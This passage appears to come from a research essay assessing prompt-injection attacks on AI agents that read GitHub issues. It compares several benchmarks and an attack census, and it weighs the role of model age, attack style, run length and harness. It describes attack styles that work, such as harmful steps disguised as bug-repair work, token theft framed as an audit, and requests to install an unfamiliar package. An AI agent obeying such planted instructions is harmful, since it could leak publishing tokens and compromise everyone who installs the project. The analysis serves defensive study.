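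| Models | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Typical attack | A harmful step presented as part of the repair | An overt instruction, usually unrelated to the task |
| Agent's job | Resolve a bug report | Triage, review, build work or coding, depending on the attack |
| Length of run | A full run by the agent | One response |
| Harness | Three commercial products | A short prompt and four mock tools |

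The newer models are probably part of the explanation, since developers report large gains in resistance to injection and none of the models in the replay was tested in IssueTrojanBench. But they can't be all of it, because older models also resisted overt attacks, as Sonnet 4.6 mostly did in CodeIPI. In *GitInject*, which used live workflows, an issue that presented token theft as a security audit failed against agents running older Claude and Gemini models.

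The style of attack is therefore the most plausible main cause. Most attacks in the census request something unrelated to the task, whereas the requests in IssueTrojanBench look like ordinary work. Luna's results in the replay hint at the same pattern, since it was weakest against the attacks closest to a triage agent's job. Hiding the text is an unlikely explanation, because hidden requests in IssueTrojanBench succeeded as often as visible ones.

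Stopping after one response probably made the models look safer. If an agent read a file first and obeyed the planted instruction two steps later, the replay would count it as resistant, but a full run would record the harm. A longer run also gives the model time to notice the danger, though SABER found that it may do so only after causing damage.

The imitated harness could make attacks look more or less successful than they would be against a real project. A real project's prompt may warn the agent about untrusted text, or it may separate the stranger's words from the maintainer's less clearly than the imitation did.

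Researchers have isolated some of these factors in other settings. IssueTrojanBench varied the harness while keeping the model fixed. *Beyond the Payload* varied the user's task, also with the model fixed, but its attacks were planted in a project's files instead of an issue.

No study has yet separated the effect of the model's age from that of the attack's style. That would require testing the newer models in the same products on IssueTrojanBench's 24 requests, and the older models on the 43 real attacks. Nor has anyone compared a single response with a full run on the same attacks, or the imitated agents with the live workflows they represent. The replay is therefore good evidence that current models mostly resist the hidden attacks people have posted so far, but weak evidence that they would refuse to install a stranger's package when a believable bug report calls for it.

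### How much a rare attack matters

The census can support the view that malicious issues are a minor problem. It found only 43 attacks in about a year. Leaving out the bait issue, the complete collection contains only 21 attacks in four months, or about one every six days across all of GitHub. The rate showed no clear upward trend, and most current models in the replay resisted every attack.

Some of the attackers may not have meant harm. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers commonly use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of security flaws. For the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. A thief would more likely use a throwaway account. Nakibly and Babo count these attempts anyway, because such services can receive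 real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher's test from a theft. That makes sense for measuring exposure, but the number of attacks by real criminals could be quite small.

Injection on the open web seems to be at a similar stage. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) found 15,300 planted instructions in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 13 per million. This is close to GitHub's rate of 16 per million for all hidden text aimed at AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google saw malicious cases on the web rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

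The larger problem with calling the threat minor is that the census counts only hidden text. It would have missed the issue title Khan used to demonstrate the flaw in Cline's triage workflow, a false bug report like the one about Django, a plainly visible request for an unfamiliar package, and Noma's imitation of a sales executive. Nobody knows how often people try such visible attacks, which include some of the most effective that researchers have demonstrated.

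The average also includes millions of projects, most of which probably have no agent reading their issues. Attackers mostly chose projects that had one, and some studied the workflow first. An attacker who steals a publishing token from such a project can affect everyone who installs its software, as the Cline compromise showed. Four attacks in six months is therefore serious for a project like gemini-cli if its agent has a shell and a valuable token.

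The evidence suggests that these attacks are rare but targeted, so their rarity doesn't make them a minor threat. Nakibly and Babo largely agree, rejecting claims that attacks are already widespread or that the danger is only theoretical. For a small project with no automatic agent, the risk from hidden issue text is currently close to zero, but a well-known project that runs a privileged agent on every new issue should expect an attempted attack.
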